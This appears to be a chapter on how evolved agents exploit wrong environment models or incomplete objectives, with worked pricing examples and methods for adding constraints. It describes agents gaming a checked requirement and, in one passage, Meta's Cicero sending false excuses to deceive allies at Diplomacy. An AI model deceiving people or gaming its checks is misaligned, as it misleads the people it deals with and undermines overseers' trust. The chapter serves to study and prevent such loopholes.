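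A tester can also use several competing models to choose the next test. Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson alternated between fitting candidate models to the available data and searching for the test on which their predictions differed most. They added each result to the data for the next round of fitting. Applied to the two pricing models, this method would avoid prices near $2, where both predict similar sales, and propose the highest joint price the tester allows. At $5, for example, one model predicts 1,000 customers and the other 35.

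This only works if one of the candidates contains the missing feature, or if the search can build it. If every candidate assumes that everyone buys, they will all predict 1,000 customers, and their agreement will look like certainty.

### Refitting the model to what the strategy does

Another approach uses the evolved strategies to determine what data to collect. In evolutionary surrogate-assisted prescription, which *Neuroevolution of Behavior* describes in detail, a network called the predictor learns from past records how an action in a given situation affects the outcome, so it can stand in for the real world. Evolution then breeds a second network, the prescriptor, to choose the action, and scores each candidate with the predictor. Once a good prescriptor is in use, its results go into the records, the predictor learns from the larger set, and the cycle repeats.

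The new data come from the situations and actions that the prescriptor selects. If it selects them because the predictor overestimates their outcomes, the actual outcomes will be worse than predicted, and training on them will correct the predictor for those cases. In a random sample of actions, such cases might be too rare to have much influence.

In a simple test of this cycle, the situation is a number $x$, the action is a number $y$, and the best action follows a sine wave. The score falls in proportion to the distance from the wave. In each episode, the program adds one randomly chosen pair $(x, y)$ and its true score to the training data, retrains the predictor and evolves the prescriptors for 20 generations. After 15 episodes, the predictor was still badly wrong, and the policy that maximized the predicted score was highly irregular. But the top evolved prescriptor was much closer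 to the true wave, and it had converged on the wave by episode 75. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, needed more than 3,000 episodes for a good approximation.

*Neuroevolution of Behavior* explains that good prescriptors survive for several generations while the predictor keeps changing. A prescriptor that exploits an error in one predictor loses its advantage when the next predictor doesn't have that error, so only strategies that score well with many predictors last. This doesn't protect against an error that all the predictors share.

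*World Models* proposes a similar cycle for tasks harder than the Doom scenario. The agent would return to the real environment to gather new observations, and the predictive network would train on them before the next round of evolution. Ha and Schmidhuber didn't need to repeat the cycle for their simple tasks, so their results don't show how well it would have stopped agents from extinguishing fireballs.

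Refitting has limits, as the pricing example shows. Suppose the two sellers charge $5 and get 35 customers between them, when the model had predicted 1,000. Adjusting the model's price sensitivity won't help, because the formula predicts 1,000 customers in total for any sensitivity, so the designer has to change the formula. A flexible neural network could learn that sales collapse at $5, but it might still be wrong about prices that nobody had tried.

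The source of the new data also matters. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* describes a land-use project whose predictor learned from BLUE, an existing simulator of carbon emissions. More results from BLUE could help the predictor imitate BLUE, but they couldn't correct a mistake in BLUE itself. Each round of real data, though, requires deploying a strategy that may be bad, which is a serious risk in medicine.

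### Telling an incomplete objective from a wrong model

A strange strategy can arise without an error. Galán (2009), in *Errors and artefacts in agent based modelling*, points out that a modeller often can't know in advance what a complex simulation should produce. An unexpected result may be a legitimate consequence of the assumptions, or it may come from a mistake in the design, the code or the way the program runs. With evolved agents, the simulation may also be right but the objective incomplete.

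To tell these cases apart, the designer should first stop the search and keep the strategy fixed, because otherwise the strategy may change in response to each check.

1. Check the calculation. Run the strategy again with shorter time steps and a wider number format, and test quantities that must balance, such as energy or the total number of customers. If the score collapses, the code doesn't do what the designer intended.
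2. List everything the model predicts for this strategy, including outcomes that don't count towards the score. If the prediction itself contains something the designer would reject, the objective is incomplete.
3. If every predicted outcome looks acceptable, compare the strategy with the data behind the model. Look for prices outside the observed range, unusual combinations of actions, and actions repeated more often than anyone has repeated them before.
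4. Try the strategy outside the model, or take a small step towards it, and compare each prediction with the result. If the predictions fail, the model is wrong. If they hold and the result meets the intended goal, the strategy is a real discovery.

The second step needs no new data. For the seller selected on margin, the simulation correctly predicts 2.5 customers and $10 of profit at a price of $5. The designer can tell from reading that result that it is unwanted. For the two sellers selected on profit, the same simulation predicts 500 loyal customers each, and would predict the same at a price of $100. Nobody would object to that outcome if it were real, so the problem is probably in the model.

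| Strategy | What the model predicts | What happens outside the model | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller selected on margin, $5 | 2.5 customers, $10 profit | The same | Incomplete objective |
| Two sellers selected on profit, $5 | 500 customers each, $2,000 profit each | 18 customers each, $71 profit each | Wrong demand model |
| Aircraft controller | Almost no braking force | Enormous force | Error in the code |
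| Doom controller, temperature 0.10 | 2,086 steps survived | 193 steps survived | Wrong learned model |
| Multiplexer program with very few rules | Correct answers | Correct for all 2,048 inputs | Real discovery |

Comparing only the total score in the fourth step can be misleading, because errors may cancel. If a model predicts twice as many customers as the seller gets but half the true margin, the predicted profit will be right.

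A small price rise is safer than a full trial, but its effect is harder to detect. If both sellers raise their price from $2.00 to $2.20, the model without an option to leave predicts no change in total sales, while the model with it predicts a drop from 937 to 908, or about 3 percent. If total sales normally vary by 5 percent from week to week, the sellers would need more than 20 weeks at each price before the drop reached twice its standard error. A larger price rise would give a faster answer but risk losing more sales.

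Some cases stay undecided. In the coffee experiment with random prices, the third step gives a reason to doubt the result, because some prices were outside the range of the data for two of the brands. But only a trial in a shop could show whether the high profits were a real opportunity or a mistake in Casper.

The diagnosis can also change after a repair. The objective and the model may both be wrong, and an obvious flaw in the objective can keep the search from reaching an error in the model. If the designer replaces margin with profit in a simulation where both sellers share a price and nobody can leave, the price still ends at the cap, but the demand model is now the cause. Each repair is therefore a reason to run the search and the checks again.

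### Why a sensible strategy doesn't validate the model

A price at the cap is a visible warning that the environment model may be wrong, but a wrong model can easily produce a sensible price. The separately evolving sellers settled on a reasonable $2 in a market that buyers couldn't leave. Their strategy never exploited this error, so it provided no evidence about that part of the model.

Two errors can also cancel. If two identical sellers compete for buyers who can't leave, the price at which neither gains by changing is

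$$p = c + \frac{2}{k},$$

where $c$ is the unit cost and $k$ is the buyers' sensitivity to price. The original example has $c = 1$ and $k = 2$, which gives $2. A model that sets the cost at $1.50 and the sensitivity at 4 also gives $2. Both models would produce the same evolved price, but the first predicts a profit of $500 for each seller and the second only $250.

Galán quotes an observation by Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein that large-scale patterns in models with many agents often survive changes to how individual agents perform, which makes bugs harder to detect. A simulated market could show plausible price cycles even if the code for some of its consumers is wrong.

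Researchers often accept this kind of resemblance anyway. Midgley, Marks and Kunchamwar criticise work that aims only for "face validity", where a model looks reasonable, and that leaves further testing to the reader. They add that even face validity may be harder to establish than it seems. Face validity is weaker still if the designer adjusted the model until its agents looked right, as happened with the first coffee agents.

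A failed search for strategies that break the model is better evidence for the model than one plausible strategy, provided the search could reach the suspect conditions. Testing a prediction on which two plausible models disagree is even better. In the last example, suppose one seller raises its price by ten cents while the other stays at $2. The first model predicts that the seller with the higher price will lose 50 of its 500 customers, and the second predicts that it will lose 99. A short trial could distinguish the models, even though they lead to the same evolved prices.

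## Adding the missing constraint

A designer who has found the missing requirement still has to build it into the search, by changing which candidates reproduce, how they score or what they can do. The pricing example is simple enough to compare the options. One seller evolves its price while its rival stays at $2, each unit costs $1, and the designer now wants at least 60 percent of the 1,000 buyers. Solving the share formula for 60 percent gives

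$$p = 2+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 1.797,$$

so every price up to about $1.80 meets the requirement. Profit rises with price all the way to $2, so the best compliant price is the highest one. It earns about $478, which is $22 less than the $500 available without the requirement.

### Rejecting candidates and charging for violations

The simplest method is to discard every candidate that breaks the requirement, which takes only a yes-or-no test. If the starting prices are random between $0 and $5, about 36 percent comply, and selection on profit then raises the survivors' prices to $1.80. Rejection fails when compliant candidates are rare, as they were among the longer coffee strings, because the test doesn't show which of the others came closest to complying.

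A penalty keeps illegal candidates in the population but lowers their scores. If the designer charges $\lambda$ dollars for each missing percentage point of share, the score becomes

$$F(p) = 1000\,(p-1)\,s(p) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\;60-100\,s(p)\big).$$

This requires a measure of how badly a candidate breaks the rule, and an exchange rate between the violation and the score. To find the smallest $\lambda$ that works, treat profit as a function of share. Its slope is

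$$1000\left[(p-1)-\frac{1}{2(1-s)}\right],$$

which at a 60 percent share is 1000 × (0.797 − 1.25), or about −$453 for a whole unit of share. The last percentage point therefore costs the seller $4.53 in profit. Earlier points cost less, so a penalty of $4.53 per missing point is just enough to make the agent comply.

| Penalty per missing point | Evolved price | Market share | Profit before penalty |
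|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.00 | 50% | $500 |
| $1.00 | $1.95 | 52% | $499 |
| $3.00 | $1.86 | 57% | $490 |
| $4.53 | $1.80 | 60% | $478 |
| $100 | $1.80 | 60% | $478 |

A designer could easily set the penalty too low by basing it on the average cost. Moving from 50 to 60 percent costs $21.64 in total, or $2.16 per point, but with a penalty of $2.16 per point, the agent stops at 55 percent and pays the penalty on the remaining five points.

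A flat fine for any shortfall has to exceed $21.64, and even then it may not work. A mutant that lowers its price from $2.00 to $1.95 still pays the full fine and earns slightly less. If mutations change the price by only a few cents, a population at $2.00 stays there no matter how large the fine is.

In the table, raising the penalty beyond $4.53 does no harm. But a very large penalty can stall the search when illegal candidates separate one group of legal candidates from another. Suppose the shop also forbids prices between $1.30 and $1.70, and the population starts at $1.20. The penalty is a fixed amount for each cent between a forbidden price and the nearer edge of the band. Profit rises by $5 to $7 per cent over the first half of the band, so with a penalty of $5 per cent, the population can cross the band in small steps and go on to $1.80. With a penalty of $10 per cent, every small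 step into the band lowers the score, so the population stays at $1.30 and earns $241. Only a single mutation of about 25 cents could get it out.

### Methods that need no exchange rate

Kalyanmoy Deb, who works on evolutionary optimisation, proposed a method in 2000 that compares candidates in pairs. A legal candidate beats an illegal one. Between two legal candidates, the one with the higher objective wins, and between two illegal ones, the one with the smaller violation wins. A score that produces the same ranking is

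$$F(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is legal,}\\ f_{\min}-\sum_j v_j(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the objective, $v_j$ is the amount by which $x$ breaks constraint $j$, and $f_{\min}$ is the lowest objective of any legal candidate in the population.

Under these rules, a seller that charges $0 and loses $982 ranks above one that charges $2 and earns $500, because only the first has enough buyers. This does no lasting harm, absurd as it looks. Sellers that charge too much evolve lower prices until they comply, those that comply evolve higher prices that earn more profit, and the two groups meet at $1.80. The designer doesn't have to decide how many dollars of profit a missing percentage point of share is worth. But with several constraints, the rules add up violations measured in different units, so the designer has to decide how many missing points of share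 count as much as a dollar over budget. The rules also reject promising candidates that break a constraint as firmly as a huge penalty does, so they would leave the population stuck at $1.30, below the forbidden band.

Rejection, penalties and Deb's rules all depend on measuring the violation accurately. Suppose the designer estimates share from a survey of 400 buyers. A seller that charges $1.85 has a true share of 57 percent, but it will appear to comply in about 15 percent of surveys. If the program stores each candidate's first result, the sellers that pass by chance earn $488 and outscore those that truly comply. If the program repeats the survey every generation and rejects the sellers that fail, a seller with exactly 60 percent fails half the time, so selection favours a safety margin. When the survivors reproduce in proportion to profit, the most successful price is about $1.69, with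 a 65 percent share and $449 of profit.

Restricting the available actions removes the need to measure share. The designer makes $1.80 the highest price that the genotype can encode, much as Midgley and colleagues gave each coffee manager four actions from the historical record. But the designer has to know in advance which actions comply, and this may change. If the rival cuts its price to $1.80, the seller stays at its cap and its share falls to about 50 percent, whereas a rule based on measured share would have pushed its price down to $1.60. If the rival raises its price to $2.50, the most profitable price is $2.28, which brings in 61 percent of buyers and $779, but the capped seller earns only $640.

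A designer who doesn't want to choose a minimum share in advance can keep profit and share as separate objectives. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, and the search tries to keep a spread of them. Here the front is every price from the lowest allowed up to $2. Prices above $2 are not on it because lowering them raises both profit and share.

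| Market share | Price | Profit | Cost of the last five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.00 | $500 | |
| 55% | $1.90 | $495 | $5 |
| 60% | $1.80 | $478 | $16 |
| 65% | $1.69 | $449 | $30 |
| 70% | $1.58 | $403 | $45 |

With this table, the designer can see what each additional five points would cost before choosing a target. But the front also includes the seller that charges nothing and loses $982, because no other seller has a larger share, so someone still has to choose. The method also becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. If two candidates' results on $m$ objectives are independent and random, the chance that one dominates the other is $2^{1-m}$. This is 1 in 2 for two objectives but 1 in 512 for ten, so with ten objectives dominance hardly ranks the candidates.

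### When both sellers need 60 percent

All of these calculations assume a rival that never reacts. If both sellers evolve and the designer gives each the same 60 percent requirement, they can't both meet it, because their shares add up to 100 percent.

One percentage point is ten buyers, so below the target a penalty of $\lambda$ per point makes each additional buyer worth $\lambda/10$ dollars more to the seller. This has the same effect on pricing as a cut in unit cost, and the price at which neither seller gains by changing becomes

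$$p = 2-\frac{\lambda}{10}.$$

With the $4.53 penalty that worked against a fixed rival, both sellers end up charging about $1.55. Each still has half the market but earns $274 instead of $500. If a designer sees that neither seller complies and raises the penalty to $10, the price falls to $1 and the profit to zero. Deb's rules do worse because the seller with the lower price always has the smaller violation, so both prices fall to the lowest value allowed.

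Both sellers could meet a requirement on profit or total sales at the same time, but one can gain market share only if the other loses it. Scoring each seller on its own profit minus its rival's has a similar effect. The two then settle at $1.50 and earn $250 each.

### Market share as an aim in its own right

A designer may still want market share in the objective if a large share today brings profit later, because a score that covers only a short period would miss that profit. Shu-Heng Chen and Chih-Chi Ni studied a market of this kind by evolving firms with genetic algorithms. In *Simulating the Ecology of Oligopoly Games with Genetic Algorithms*, Ni and Chen (1999) report that collusive pricing was not the dominant outcome even with only three firms. They started from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which economists often treat as equivalent to a market with a few competing sellers.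 In *Simulating the Ecology of Oligopolistic Competition with Genetic Algorithms*, Chen and Ni (2000) reject this equivalence because the payoffs in their market are path-dependent, meaning that what a set of prices earns depends on what happened before. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same pair of moves always earns the same payoffs.

Path dependence can make it profitable to win customers first and earn money later. The extreme case is predatory pricing, in which a firm accepts losses or low profits to drive out a rival. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) lists four conditions a model must meet to allow this: firms set prices repeatedly, present choices affect later outcomes, a firm can recover its early losses, and its rival can leave the market.

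In the version of the pricing example where buyers can choose not to buy, two competing sellers charge about $1.95 and earn $446 a week each. Suppose one of them cuts its price to cost and earns nothing for ten weeks, after which the rival runs out of cash and leaves for good. The survivor then maximises its profit by charging about $2.60, earning $1,104 a week. It gave up $4,460 during the price war and gains $658 a week afterwards, so it is ahead after seven more weeks. Selection on total profit would favour this strategy over 50 weeks but not over 15. If the rival can return as soon as prices rise, the seller never recovers the profit it gave up.

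So a profit score already gives weight to market share if it covers enough time and the model includes the ways in which share pays off. Adding share to the score separately could count the same benefit twice. (The seller would also be engaged in a practice that competition law often forbids, which is one more requirement that the profit score leaves out.)

Managers and business scholars have argued about market-share targets for decades. According to Armstrong and Collopy (1996), in *Competitor Orientation*, the usual reasons for them are that profits are hard to forecast, that a focus on profit can make managers short-sighted, and that a rival's performance provides a visible benchmark. Market share is also correlated with profitability. Armstrong and Green (2007), in *Competitor-oriented Objectives*, cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies with an average elasticity of 0.20, so a firm with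 a 10 percent larger share tended to be about 2 percent more profitable. But they point out that a better product would raise both, so the correlation doesn't show that pursuing share raises profit.

Armstrong and Collopy tested how people behave when they can compare themselves with a competitor. Their 1,016 participants, mostly MBA students, chose between a low price that always earned their firm $40 million and a high price that always earned it $80 million. Some participants saw only these figures, while others also saw the competitor's results. In the "harm" version, a low price made the competitor lose $100 million, and in the "beat" version, it left the competitor with less profit than the participant's firm. Armstrong and Green report how many participants chose the less profitable price.

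| Version | Five-year figures | Twenty-year figures |
|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 14% of 65 | 12% of 42 |
| Harm | 34% of 139 | 45% of 40 |
| Beat | 60% of 60 | 30% of 40 |

Reviewers objected that participants may have expected to drive the competitor out and profit later, so the researchers added the twenty-year version. Armstrong and Green say the longer horizon had only modest effects. This is fair for the harm version, but the share halved in the beat version, so hopes of later profit may explain part of the five-year result. Both figures remain well above the 12 to 14 percent in the group that saw no competitor.

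Armstrong and Collopy describe an older experiment designed to remove the profit motive. Two players each choose black or red. If both choose black, each gets 3 points, and if both choose red, each gets nothing. If they differ, the player who chose red gets 3 and the other gets 1. Red therefore never earns a player more than black would have, but it is the only way to beat the other player. In 20 of 22 pairs, the players both chose red more often than they both chose black. An evolved agent scored on the difference between its points and its opponent's would also learn to choose red, because red improves that difference by 2 whatever the opponent does.

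The field evidence is weaker. Armstrong and Collopy rated the stated pricing goals of 20 large American companies from 1 (only profit) to 11 (only increasing market share) and compared the ratings with returns on investment from 1938 to 1982. The correlation was negative in all five nine-year periods, ranging from −0.37 to −0.54. All four companies that pursued only profit survived, but four of the six that pursued only market share did not. With 20 firms, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.45 in size to be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test, and only the earliest period clearly does. The five periods also involve the same firms, so they aren't independent evidence. DuPont, General Electric and Union Carbide were at the profit end of the scale, while a grocery chain, a meatpacker and a steel company were near the other end, so the ratings may partly reflect differences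 between industries.

*Competitor Orientation and the Evolution of Business Markets* (2014) argues that competition need not eliminate the pursuit of market share, even if that pursuit is bad for profit. Its model mixes managers who maximise profit with managers who also enjoy beating others, and selects them on profit alone. In a pricing game with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, selection doesn't remove the competitive managers. In the game of Chicken, where both sides do badly if neither yields, they thrive and can take over the population.

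Reputation makes this possible. Suppose two firms promote rival technical standards, with invented payoffs. If one insists and the other yields, the first earns 4 and the second earns 1. If both insist, each loses 2, and if both yield, each earns 2. A manager known to insist every time will earn 4 against a profit-maximising opponent, because yielding for 1 is better than losing 2. When two profit-maximisers meet and each insists 40 percent of the time, neither can do better by changing, and each earns 1.6 on average. Stubborn managers therefore do better than profit-maximisers until they make up 44 percent of the population, when clashes between them become common enough to stop their share from growing.

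This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Collopy, because a competitive manager can earn more than its neighbours while making the whole population poorer. Selecting on profit alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a designer will get agents that behave like pure profit maximisers. As a default, the evidence favours scoring profit over a long period and adding a minimum share only for a specific reason.

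### Declared limits in land-use planning

A real case from land-use planning combines two of these methods. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* describes a project that evolved neural networks to propose changes in land use. For each cell of a map, a network receives the location, the year and the percentage of land in each category, and outputs new percentages. The main objective is to minimise the carbon emissions from the change, measured in tons of carbon per hectare.

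With only this objective, a network could score well by changing most of the land, mainly to forest, causing enormous hardship for the people who live from it. The researchers therefore added a second objective, minimising the percentage of land changed, and kept a Pareto front of the two. They also barred the networks from changing primary vegetation, because whatever grows back after its destruction counts as secondary, and from expanding or shrinking cities, because other decision-makers plan those for other reasons.

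Different methods suit the two requirements because only one involves a trade-off. In the researchers' view, no reduction in emissions elsewhere would justify destroying primary forest, so ruling it out is enough. How much farmland to convert is a matter of degree, and they leave that choice to the decision-maker.

The evolved networks did better than two simple rules, one that converted all other types of land to forest evenly and one that started with the types that emitted most. They did so by finding the places where a change had the largest effect and changing as much land as possible there. *Neuroevolution of Behavior* presents this as a useful discovery, and it is one on the stated objectives. But the percentage of land changed is only a stand-in for economic cost, which the researchers found difficult to predict. A plan that converts nearly all the farmland in a few districts can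 score better than one that converts a little in every district, even if it ruins those few. Whether the evolved plans would ruin any districts depends on local economies, which neither objective includes.

### How a repaired objective gets a new loophole

A repair removes one profitable violation, and selection then favours the next most profitable one. The new violation often exploits the way the designer wrote the repair. Suppose the designer checks the 60 percent requirement only in the last week of a simulated year. An agent that can keep track of the week will charge $2 for 51 weeks and $1.80 in the last one. If the designer instead checks the average share over the year, the agent gains nothing by varying the price, because each additional point of share costs more than the one before. Its best strategy is then to charge $1.80 all year.

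Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, shows how a constraint on one behaviour can encourage a related one. Its developers trained it not to misstate its plans. Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, on what happened when Cicero was about to betray an ally. The program generated honest messages, but a second filter rejected them as strategically harmful, so Cicero sent nothing. In the next round it would often apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time, and the ally often believed it. Cicero wasn't an evolved agent, but its constraint had a similar gap, because it covered statements about plans but not silence or false excuses.

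A designer can also place constraints in the environment model. In another project in *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, researchers evolved policies for COVID-19 restrictions, scored by predicted cases and the total strictness of the restrictions. They capped predicted cases according to the local population and prevented the predictor from forecasting more cases under stricter measures. Without such limits, an evolved policy could have exploited an impossible forecast. However, the evaluation covered only 90 days, so any harm after that would not have affected a policy's score.

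Because repairs have these gaps, designers add them in rounds. They run the search, inspect the best strategies, decide which requirement each bad one breaks, and add that requirement by one of the methods above. Several habits make this more reliable:

- Keep every exploit that has turned up so far and score it again after each repair. All of them should now do badly, and a legitimate strategy that used to score well should still do so.
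- Restart from a population that predates the exploit. Otherwise the search begins with descendants of a strategy that has just become illegal, which is a problem if the program rejects illegal candidates.
- Raise a penalty in steps when the right exchange rate is unknown. In the pricing example, a penalty that starts at $1 and rises by 50 cents a round produces compliance at $5, after eight increases.
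- Check whether every agent can satisfy the new rule at the same time. The price war between two sellers who both needed 60 percent came from skipping this check.

No number of rounds can prove that the list of requirements is complete. But a round that finds no new exploit is stronger evidence of completeness if the search can still find the earlier exploits when the designer removes the fixes for them.

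### What constraints cost in discoveries

Every constraint removes some strategies, and a few may have been good. Dharna and colleagues consider this a fundamental challenge, because agents find loopholes and make discoveries through the same creativity. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for an operator's mistake. The move was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board, while players learn to use shoulder hits only on the third or fourth. It helped win the game, and players have since adopted the idea. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of one or two hundred dollars, where people rarely bet much more than the pot. Professionals now use such bets too. Limiting the two programs to customary human play would have ruled out both discoveries.

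*Neuroevolution of Behavior* quantifies this loss with a constructed example. Three experts each propose a set of actions, and each set has a utility of 1 in the situation it was made for. A method that can only choose among complete expert proposals never gets more than 1. A method that starts from the same proposals but can recombine and mutate them reaches 3 in one situation and 5 in another, partly by adding an action that no expert had suggested. The payoffs were chosen to illustrate the loss, so the example shows only that the loss can be large.

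The usual reply is to constrain results and leave methods open. AlphaGo followed the rules of Go but not its conventions, and Libratus's bets were legal in no-limit poker. In the pricing example, a minimum share of 60 percent constrains the result, while a price cap of $1.80 is a guess about how to reach that share. When the rival raises its price to $2.50, the cap costs the seller $139 a week and the minimum share costs nothing.

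A convention can contain a requirement that nobody has written down. The coffee managers' four customary prices, for example, looked like a needless limit but had kept the agents from flooding the market in the first seven weeks. A designer can loosen one convention at a time in simulation and examine what the agents do before deciding whether to keep the convention. If the score barely changes, as with the $22 difference between the constrained and unconstrained sellers, keeping the constraint lowers the score very little. If the score jumps, either the agents have discovered something useful or the objective is missing another requirement, and the designer has to look at the strategy to know which.
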